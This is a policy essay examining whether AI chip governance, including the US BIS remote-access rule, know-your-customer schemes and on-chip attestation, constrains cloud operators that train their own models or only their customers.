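# Whether AI chip governance must constrain the cloud operator as well as its customers

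## What a cloud operator is and which roles it can hold at once

A cloud operator is a company that runs data centres and controls the computers inside them. Some operators rent those computers to other firms over the internet, some keep them for their own products, and the largest do both. Policy papers often call such a company a "compute provider", where "compute" means computing power. Operators interest AI policymakers because developers train and run almost all advanced AI models in these data centres, and because an operator can see who is using its computers and can switch them off.

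### Chips, data centres and training runs

The basic machine is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built to do the enormous amount of simple arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. It multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, many at a time. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known accelerators, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how chips are grouped and housed in a data centre. A node is a single computer, which may contain several accelerators. Linked nodes that can work on the same job form a cluster. The data centre houses the clusters and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections.

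To make a new model, a developer sets thousands of accelerators to work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers against a large body of data. This is a training run. Answering users' requests with the finished model is inference, which also takes a great many chips once the model is popular. Regulators who want to single out the largest training runs usually count FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that go into them. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, drew its main reporting line at 10^26 operations. The sum behind such a count is short:

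total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per chip per second

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and forty thousand would need about 72 days. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud operators already have most of the data for this calculation because they bill by the chip-hour, but an outside regulator does not have these records.

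Many AI developers rent computing power because building a large data centre costs so much. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public estimate of who holds the world's AI chips, OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Very large operators are usually called "hyperscalers", a term that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* applies, among US companies, to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. By Epoch AI's estimate, these five held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures rest on company disclosures and analysts' guesses, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

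### Landlord, developer, designer

The role most people associate with the cloud is renting out chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI thinks they are almost certainly also the three largest providers of rented chips for AI work. Neoclouds are newer operators whose main business is renting out AI chips. TechSpot's *Google is spending billions to turn its TPU chips into a real* names CoreWeave and Nebius as neoclouds closely aligned with Nvidia. The operator and its customer are separate companies with a contract between them, and each has its own records of what the customer did.

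That separation disappears when an operator trains models itself. The four largest hyperscalers all have divisions that work on large general-purpose models. Epoch AI judges the labs at Google and Meta much more advanced than those at Microsoft and Amazon, and presumes that the Google and Meta labs use much more computing power. In Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg has since called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence.

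The third role is chip design. According to TechSpot, Google engineer Jeff Dean calculated in 2013 that if 100 million people used a speech model for a few minutes a day, Google would need to double its number of computers. Google designed the TPU in response, used it only internally at first, and later rented it out through its cloud. Amazon has its own Trainium and Inferentia chips. Microsoft and Meta also have chip programmes, though Epoch AI notes that they produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon do.

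An in-house chip, in the strict sense, is one that an operator designs for its own data centres and does not sell as hardware. The TPU no longer fully fits this definition. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own sites in the second quarter of 2026, while keeping most of them for itself or its cloud. By October, TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta, according to *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Amazon is also widening the supply of its chips, according to the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch in *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026), so Trainium may not stay exclusively in Amazon's own data centres.

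Meta is hard to classify as a cloud operator. Epoch AI lists it as having no cloud division, but in July 2026 The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power* cited unnamed insiders who said Meta planned to sell both raw computing capacity and access to models running on its machines. Those plans could still have changed.

| Company | Landlord to AI developers | Developer of its own models | Designer of its own chips |
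|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes; Anthropic and Meta are tenants | Yes; Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models | Yes; TPUs, now also on sale |
| Amazon | Yes; Anthropic is a tenant | Yes, apparently well behind Google and Meta | Yes; Trainium and Inferentia |
| Microsoft | Yes; OpenAI is a tenant | Yes, apparently well behind Google and Meta | Yes, in much smaller numbers |
| Meta | Planned as of July 2026 | Yes; the Muse models | Yes, in much smaller numbers |
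| CoreWeave (a neocloud) | Yes; OpenAI and Meta are tenants | No frontier model | No; aligned with Nvidia |

The columns don't show that companies in different rows also rent computing capacity from one another. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* describes a contract worth billions of dollars under which Meta rents TPUs from Google to develop new models. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, now rents out chips originally meant for xAI's models. The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* puts its deals at $1.25 billion a month with Anthropic and $920 million a month with Google. Under a rule that required every cloud operator to check its customers, Google would check Meta and SpaceX would check Google, but nobody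 would check Google's own use of the chips in its data centers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.74 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, nearly all of it rented. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and xAI, now SpaceXAI, 0.62 million. These last three belong to companies with large data centres of their own, and together they account for 52% of the five developers' total. That share is rough, because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million and Meta rents part of what it uses. Still, a rule that covered only outside customers would plausibly miss a large part of frontier development.

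### The operator as go-between

Governments rely largely on AI developers to tell them what they are doing, and developers have growing reasons to distort what they report. Heim and colleagues therefore propose putting cloud operators between the regulator and the developer, with legal duties of their own. Banks already play a similar role when they look for money laundering, as do airlines when they verify passengers' identities and deny boarding. The arrangement is efficient because one operator serves many developers and can identify the few that matter by how much computing power they use.

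Heim and colleagues describe four capacities in which a cloud operator can act. In the first, securing, the operator guards the building, controls access to the machines and defends the network, which helps protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. They think current measures can probably stop opportunistic attackers if the customer also invests in security, but not expert attackers with money and patience.

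Record keeping takes little extra work, because operators already log who used what for billing. The logs show a government how computing power is spread across the economy, and after an accident they help investigators trace a model to the people who trained it.

Verifying takes more effort. The operator compares what a customer has declared with the activity on the operator's machines. For example, a developer might claim to be training several small models that fall under a reporting threshold when it is really training one large one. The operator can detect the mismatch from the pattern and amount of use. Heim and colleagues think this will probably work for recognising large training runs and estimating their size. But without reading the customer's code or data, an operator cannot yet confirm which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

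Enforcing is the least precise of the four roles. An operator can refuse service, ration it, or withhold it until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a large run. Closing a customer's account is routine, but stopping one model while leaving the customer's other work alone would again require inspecting the code or data, at least with today's tools.

The know-your-customer (KYC) check is the part of this scheme that has advanced furthest in policy. It means establishing who a customer is, and who owns it, before serving it. Egan and Heim took the idea from banking. They proposed that the US government require operators to check customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, report high-risk customers and deny service to some of them. In 2023 they also wrote that having large technology companies monitor and record their own internal use in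 the same way "could be desirable", but that this needed more research.

A year later, Heim and colleagues argued more firmly that a major technology company should not be able to escape the guidelines by labelling its use "internal provisions" or failing to identify itself as a customer. They prefer "compute provider" to "cloud" partly because the wider term includes firms such as Meta that mainly supply themselves. This makes clear who falls within the rules but not who does the checking, since a company that is its own customer would be comparing its own declaration with its own logs.

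Heim and colleagues address that difficulty in a short section on regulating the operators themselves. They describe operators as agents as well as intermediaries, who set prices, choose customers and give some of them better service than others. Checking on operators becomes much more important once they have the job of screening developers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and investigations, a registry in which sellers report every sale and transfer of advanced chips, and perhaps licences like those that operators of critical infrastructure hold in other industries.

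They want further safeguards when the operator is also the developer, as with Google, or has close financial ties to the developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon does with Anthropic. Both sides of such a pair profit from rapid progress, which creates "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest additional outside scrutiny, a scheme for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, prudential regulation that would make an operating licence or access to the newest chips depend on the operator being fit for the role. Antitrust law might also limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude.

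So the best-known case for using operators as enforcers also includes a case for watching them, but that second case is much less developed. The technical chapters explain in detail how an operator could classify a customer's workload, while the remedies for a dishonest operator rely mostly on inspectors, licensing offices and whistleblowers. An inspector at a data centre still needs independent evidence to check the operator's logs against, which the chips themselves might provide.

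### Evidence from the chip

An on-chip mechanism is a feature in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls the device) that reports or limits where the chip is used, who uses it or what they use it for. Designs range from location reports to caps on use. Many depend on remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and software that a distant party can check. That party, such as a regulator or a treaty body, is called the verifier.

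In a typical exchange, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software loaded on it, combines it with the random number, and signs the result with a secret key. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has vouched for. A correct signature shows that a genuine chip with that software produced the answer, and the random number shows that the answer is not a replay of an old one. The exchange provides no information about chips the verifier did not query.

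The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds the secret key, and every signed statement depends on it. Anyone who can copy the key out of the chip, or persuade the manufacturer to vouch for a false one, can produce valid signatures on false statements. It therefore matters whether the cloud operator also designed the chip. Google designs the TPUs it runs, whereas the signing part of an Nvidia GPU run by Amazon was made by another company.

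Whether any of this is good enough depends on the threat model, which specifies who might break the rules and what each party can do. A dishonest customer can rent under a false name or split a large training run among several operators, but it normally cannot open the server, replace the firmware or edit the billing records. A dishonest operator can attempt all of these because it controls the building, the network and the logs, and it may have designed the chip. A meter that accurately records a customer's usage may be of little use against an operator that maintains the meter and transmits its data. Anyone designing a regime for AI chips therefore has to decide early on whether the operator only enforces the rules or must also be bound by them.

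## Listing what current rules take on the operator's word

The most far-reaching rule now in force for cloud operators is an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026 with immediate effect and will take comments until 19 January 2027. Its central provision, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will give large amounts of computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. Most of the facts that decide whether a supplier needs a licence are in the operator's records.

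Several other duties, some since revoked or vetoed, similarly depend on the operator. A whistleblower or an intelligence agency might expose any false record, so the table's last column names only those who would probably come across one in their ordinary work.

| Duty | Whom it watches | Who produces the evidence | Who would notice a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen customers for ownership by restricted companies (744.24) | The operator's customers | The operator, which shows its checks to the chip supplier | The supplier, if the file conflicts with something it already knows |
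| Keep restricted companies' access at or below 12,000,000 TPP, or get a licence (744.24) | The operator and those customers | The operator, from its allocation records and network layout | Nobody outside the operator |
| Get a licence when the use of installed chips changes (744.24) | The operator | The operator, by coming forward | Nobody outside the operator |
| Use the exclusion for recommender systems (744.24) | The customer's workload | The supplier, repeating what the operator and customer state | Nobody without access to the workload |
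| Report monthly on chips sent to US-headquartered companies in five countries (743.10) | Exporters and recipients | The exporter | The recipient, if it is a separate company |
| Screen remote users of chips licensed for China (January 2026 rule) | The recipient's remote users | The recipient | Nobody outside the recipient |
| Deploy Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia's requirement) | Non-US neoclouds | Nvidia software in the operator's data centre | Nvidia |
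| Report large clusters (Executive Order 14110, revoked) | Anyone who holds a cluster, including for its own use | The holder | Nobody outside the holder |
| Meet the terms of the Data Center Validated End User programme (rescinded) | The operator | The operator | US officials on a site visit |
| Identify large customers and be able to shut them down (California's SB 1047, vetoed) | The operator's customers | The operator | The state attorney general, after asking for the records |

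### Knowing the customer's customer

Since October 2023, US rules have restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the seller sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

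The rule concerns companies headquartered in Macau or in one of the twenty-odd countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in one of these places ("restricted companies"). A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that its chips are going to a data centre that provides or will provide restricted companies with more than the permitted amount of computing power. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier with good reason for suspicion can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking.

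A note to the BIS rule requires the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which must cover whether restricted persons own or control any of its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls these requirements "layered", with the operator checking its customers and the supplier checking the operator.

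This does constrain operators, since one that keeps no customer file, or won't share it, may be unable to buy chips. But the presumption applies to missing information, so a complete and plausible file with false entries would not trigger it. The supplier wants to make the sale and normally can't see what happens inside the data centre.

The operator in turn depends on what customers tell it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to obtain statements from customers about their intended use, including model training, and to include audit, suspension and termination rights in their contracts. A claim about use can therefore pass from the customer to the operator and then to the supplier before it reaches BIS, which may not ask for it. False statements to BIS are an offence under export law, but enforcement depends on someone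 discovering them.

Indirect customers make the task harder. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble, which says the licence requirement also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. An operator can look up a customer's owners in a company register, but it is much less likely to find out who the customer is training a model for, given the limits Heim and colleagues found on what an operator can see.

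### Counting to 12,000,000

The permitted amount of access is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's power: its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

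TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

An operator therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100, or with 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. For newer products, the same calculation in the National Law Review article gives 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five GB200 racks of 72 chips each.

That is a small installation by the standards of frontier AI. If each of the 758 chips sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the group would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that triggered Executive Order 14110's main reporting requirement for training runs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also calls the TPP threshold low, and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, let exporters send a customer more than twice as much without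 a licence. Because TPP measures the rate of work and not its duration, a tenant can use 700 H100s all year without reaching the threshold but apparently exceeds it by using 800 for a week.

Law firms differ on how to count computing power toward the threshold. WilmerHale adds together the access of all restricted companies at a site, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group separately. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's. Under both readings, the number comes from the operator's own allocation system.

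Whether two sites count as one also rests on the operator's word. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by putting 500 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted companies from the rest. But a dishonest operator could draw a network diagram showing a separation it never made, and an outsider would need access to the network equipment or its traffic to tell the difference.

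### When the use changes after delivery

Section 744.24 continues to apply after the sale. If a foreign data centre has used its chips for local customers and later gives restricted companies access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner, operator or other party that makes the change must obtain the licence, even if it had nothing to do with the original import.

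This rule therefore regulates the operator directly, with a duty to stop or seek permission. But only the operator is certain to know when that duty has arisen. The supplier must warn the buyer at the time of sale that a later change of use requires a licence, and National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether they can detect changes after delivery. A supplier that wants to detect them will usually have to ask the operator.

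Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale finds this part of the rule unclear because it does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift and does not define "significant" computing power, though BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Under the published scheme, BIS has no list of these operators, so it depends on them to come forward.

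An older provision, section 744.23, creates another duty to disclose. BIS now interprets it as having required a licence since 2023 for chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including a company that remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's total computing power. BIS says companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Determining whether a tenant used 49% or 51% of a data centre in 2024 depends on the operator's usage logs, and an operator that finds 51% has an obvious incentive to look for a way of counting that gives a lower figure.

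The rule has one exclusion based on how the chips are used. Suppliers need no licence under section 744.24 if the restricted company uses the chips exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The supplier must file a report with BIS that includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate text, images, video or software. Katten warns that the preamble seems to give operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, which conflicts with the rule's text.

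Applying the recommender exclusion requires judging what the chips are computing, which is among the hardest things for even an honest operator to verify. The same chips can rank videos in the morning and train a language model at night. The operator might notice the change in use, but the supplier that signs the report would not see it.

### The exclusion for US-headquartered companies

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is too high. This requirement does not apply if the final recipient has its headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in the United States. For these exempt exports, the exporter must file monthly reports under a new section 743.10, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The reports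 list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, but not how the chips are used after they arrive.

American ownership therefore exempts an operator from the country licence but not from section 744.24. WilmerHale notes that the data-centre rule has no exception for sites that US-headquartered companies operate. An American hyperscaler may receive chips in Malaysia without a licence but still need one before renting 758 H100s there to a Chinese company.

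The monthly report is most useful when the exporter and the recipient are different companies, because investigators can compare their records. If a hyperscaler exports its in-house chips to its own data centre in Singapore, both sets of records belong to the same company. The supplier's check on the operator under section 744.24 also disappears. BIS could still compare the reports with customs declarations or the chip manufacturer's delivery records, but it would have to obtain them itself.

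### US sites and a company's own chips

Section 744.24 does not apply to data centres in the United States. It restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and installing a chip in Texas is none of these. The rule's note refers to the "foreign data center", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes BIS describing the target as "overseas data centers". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes the control as applying to operators outside the United States. As worded, the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents ten thousand H100s in Texas.

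The rule is less clear about an American operator that uses its own chips at its own foreign sites. The chips have been abroad since their export, so they meet the geographical condition. But the rule restricts access "to or for" a restricted company, and an American company that trains a model for itself in Finland gives no such company access. The natural reading is that it needs no licence under section 744.24, however large the training run or dangerous the model. If the company trained the model on behalf of a Chinese firm, the word "for" might bring the work within the rule. The preamble's example involves an intermediate customer, so it does not settle the case of an operator acting alone.

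Chip sales to companies headquartered in China already face a presumption of denial in most cases, wherever the data centre is. The US government thus restricts some operators' own use of chips quite severely, based on their nationality, but it has no comparable limit on American hyperscalers' own use.

A rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January 2026, relies on outside testing to confirm what a chip is, but on the recipient to report who uses it. Among its conditions for a licence, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the recipient must run "rigorous" customer checks to stop unauthorised remote access.

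### Pending bills and Nvidia's own requirement

The November rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate the sale of computing capacity as such, particularly since BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the legislation was still not law on 18 November 2026.

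The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis but would not reduce its dependence on operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that implementing the Act would require more know-your-customer checks. The Act could extend these checks to foreign customers of data centres inside the United States, whom section 744.24 leaves out. It would still not cover an American operator that trains its own models on its own chips, because that operator is not a foreign person with remote access.

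The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and also pending, would require a way of verifying the location of export-controlled chips and would make exporters tell BIS when they learn of a diversion. Location evidence from a chip could contradict an operator's inventory, which no customer file can do, but it would not show who was using a chip that was in the right building. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

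Nvidia has gone further than the statute in one respect. On 30 November 2026 it began to require neoclouds outside the United States to deploy Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring groups of GPUs. Nvidia enforces this requirement through its contracts and its control over supply. Because it is a supplier's condition rather than a government regulation, BIS cannot punish a neocloud merely for breaking it, though a refusal might count as a warning sign when a supplier considers the next sale.

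By its terms, the Nvidia requirement does not cover American operators or hyperscalers, and Nvidia has no say over chips that Google or Amazon designed. The requirement does give Nvidia data from monitoring software, whereas under section 744.24 the supplier has to rely on the customer checks that the operator shows it. But Nvidia earns money from the neocloud's growth, so it isn't an independent verifier as a regulator would be.

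### Three earlier US schemes

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, regardless of how it was used. The initial definition covered machines in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. Reaching that maximum would take about 100,000 H100 chips at their peak rate for 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 at their peak rate for 8-bit numbers.

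A hyperscaler with such a cluster would have had to report it even if it had no customers. The order thus subjected the operator itself to oversight, which section 744.24 does only where restricted companies are involved. But the order relied on the operator's own report, and its threshold was about 65 to 130 times higher than the new one. BIS proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them when the order was revoked.

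The Data Center Validated End User programme was closer to a licence for the operator itself. Under the Validated End User programme, BIS vets a foreign recipient once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a new licence each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres. Recipients had to let US officials review their sites, and the officials could compare an inventory with the machines in the building.

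In January 2025 BIS split the data-centre programme in two. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says this was because a data centre's owner, its guards, the owner of its chips and those with access to its computing power may be different parties. A "universal" authorisation let American and some allied companies build in most of the world, and a "national" one covered named locations up to a set size.

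The universal authorisation restricted the operator's own chips. Under the conditions reproduced by CustomsMobile, an operator had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. It could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power, including that of its parents and subsidiaries, outside a group of allied countries. The cap applied equally to chips that served customers and chips that trained the operator's own models. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained these terms, and it removed the data-centre programme in November 2026. The general programme for validated end users remains.

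California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill and assess whether the customer intended to train one. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years, provide them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down a customer's models promptly. These duties would have covered only customers' use of the clusters, while an operator's own training would have fallen under the bill's separate duties for developers.

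### The case for relying on operators

Many schemes have good reasons to rely on the operator. A regulator can deal with five hyperscalers more easily than with thousands of customers. Operators already keep most of the necessary records for billing, and they can cut off a customer within minutes, before any court could act. They also have a lot to lose, because an operator that BIS distrusts may be unable to buy the next generation of chips.

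Nobody can hide a data centre of several hundred megawatts, but the 95 servers that carry an operator over the TPP threshold draw only about one megawatt. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to sites of more than ten megawatts. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a statement by Malaysia's trade minister that data centres there will have to disclose GPU imports and power use. A regulator could check these disclosures against customs records and the electricity company's meter readings, neither of which the operator controls.

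The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should use a third party to prevent wrongdoing. His gatekeeper is someone who can frustrate misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, as an accountant does by refusing to certify false accounts. He gave four conditions:

- There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter.
- Private incentives for gatekeeping are missing or too weak.
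- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's preferences and market alternatives.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

A cloud operator with an outside customer meets this test fairly well. The first two conditions hold because a company in China has little to fear from an American fine, and an operator paid by the chip-hour has no commercial reason to turn it away. Checking owners and adding up chips costs little enough to meet the fourth condition, though working out the purpose of a workload may not. The third condition, reliability, is the weakest, because the customer can look for a less careful operator or, as things stand, rent from a site in the United States. A neocloud with one very large tenant may also be reluctant to lose it.

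When the operator trains the model itself, Kraakman's third condition fails. A gatekeeper works by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, but the operator already has the chips, the building and the power. Heavier penalties for poor customer screening would not help, since there is no customer to screen. The operator then needs its own gatekeeper, which could be the chip supplier if that is a separate company.

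The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) deals with gatekeepers that are separate from the wrongdoer but can be bribed. In his model, a principal employs a supervisor to observe an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the agent money, and it can hide that evidence but cannot forge it. The agent will pay the supervisor up to the amount it would gain from keeping the evidence hidden. To prevent the bribe, the principal has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as silence is worth to the agent.

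Regulators rarely pay operators for reports and rely on penalties instead. For an operator that considers keeping quiet, the corresponding condition is roughly

p × F ≥ G

where G is the gain from concealment, p the probability that someone else discovers it, and F what the operator then loses. Suppose concealment is worth $500 million and the chance of discovery is 2%. The loss would have to be at least $25 billion to deter it. With a 50% chance of discovery, $1 billion is enough. Having much to lose makes F large, but the inequality can still fail when p rests on records that only the operator keeps.

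To collude, separate companies have to agree on a price, move the money without attracting attention and trust each other afterwards. An operator that is also the developer avoids this and keeps all of G. It might still fear its own employees, since a large training run involves many people and one of them may talk. This is presumably why Heim and colleagues wanted protection for whistleblowers.

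A cloud operator can forge logs as well as withhold them, while the supervisor in Tirole's model can only withhold evidence. The situation would be closer to that model if chips signed their records with keys the operator could not access. The regulator would then also need to know which chips should have reported, so that it could treat a missing record as a warning.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, describes the general arrangement by adding an intermediary to the usual model of regulator and target. Regulators use intermediaries for operational capacity, expertise, independence or legitimacy that they lack. The arrangement also creates new routes for capture, since a target can win over the intermediary without approaching the regulator.

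Under section 744.24, BIS is the regulator, the restricted company is the target, and the chip supplier and the operator are intermediaries between them. Both intermediaries have capacity and expertise, but their independence is limited even in the ordinary case, because each earns money from the transaction it is supposed to check. If an American hyperscaler designs its own chips, exports them to its own foreign site and trains its own model there, it fills every role except the regulator's. If the site were in one of the five listed countries, BIS would still get the monthly shipping reports, but the hyperscaler itself would file them.

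## Testing the trust when the operator trains its own models

Suppose a hyperscaler trains a large model in Texas, on chips it designed, in a building it owns. Google comes closest to this in practice. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that Google trained the model on its own TPUs. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google also trained its newer Argon model on TPUs, using its own JAX and Pathways software.

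### One run, from chip delivery to finished model

Even when an operator designs its own chips, other firms have records of them because it pays those firms to help produce them. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI bases its estimate of their number mainly on Broadcom's revenue. An investigator could use Broadcom's accounts to estimate how many chips it had delivered, weeks or months before they went into use. The accounts would not show how Google used the chips.

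The research team then needs computing capacity. A tenant would pass an identity check, sign a contract and receive invoices, but the operator's own researchers ask another department, which already knows them as colleagues. That department might charge the chip-hours to the team's budget, but no outside company receives a record of the charge.

Scheduling software assigns the job to a cluster and logs which chips it used and for how long. This log is the most useful record for a regulator, who can work out the size of the run from the number of chips and the time. When a tenant rents the chips, the operator doesn't want to bill for too few hours and the tenant doesn't want to pay for too many, so both have reason to count the hours and a false entry may well start a dispute. When the operator trains its own model, the company that keeps the log also employs the team doing the training, and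 nobody loses money if the log is wrong.

The electricity company's meter measures only the whole site's consumption. A data centre may train one model, answer users' requests with another and serve several tenants at the same time.

When training ends, the operator saves the model's weights on its own storage, and its staff can start using the model. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Google's plan to give Argon "without cyber guardrails" to trusted defenders and its own teams. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google's engineers were already using the model for daily work when it launched on 30 September 2026. In one demonstration, a team of Argon agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own) found and applied changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's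 data centres. An operator can therefore use a model for consequential work before most outside customers have access to it.

A duty to watch customers does not require the operator to do anything at any step in this sequence. An operator could train a dangerous model this way and truthfully certify that it had complied with every rule about customers.

### How much computing power this involves

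The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest owners at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. It calculates each owner's share from the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide by then.

| Owner | Computing power owned | Share of world total | Used by its own frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | About 1.58 million (range 1.0 to 2.5 million) |
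| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | Unknown |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% | Unknown |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | 11% | About 1.00 million (range 0.6 to 1.6 million), some of it rented |

Google also supplies more of its own chips than the other hyperscalers do. About three quarters of its computing power comes from its TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the others rely mostly on Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can also train models without an outside customer, but at least a separate company designed most of their chips.

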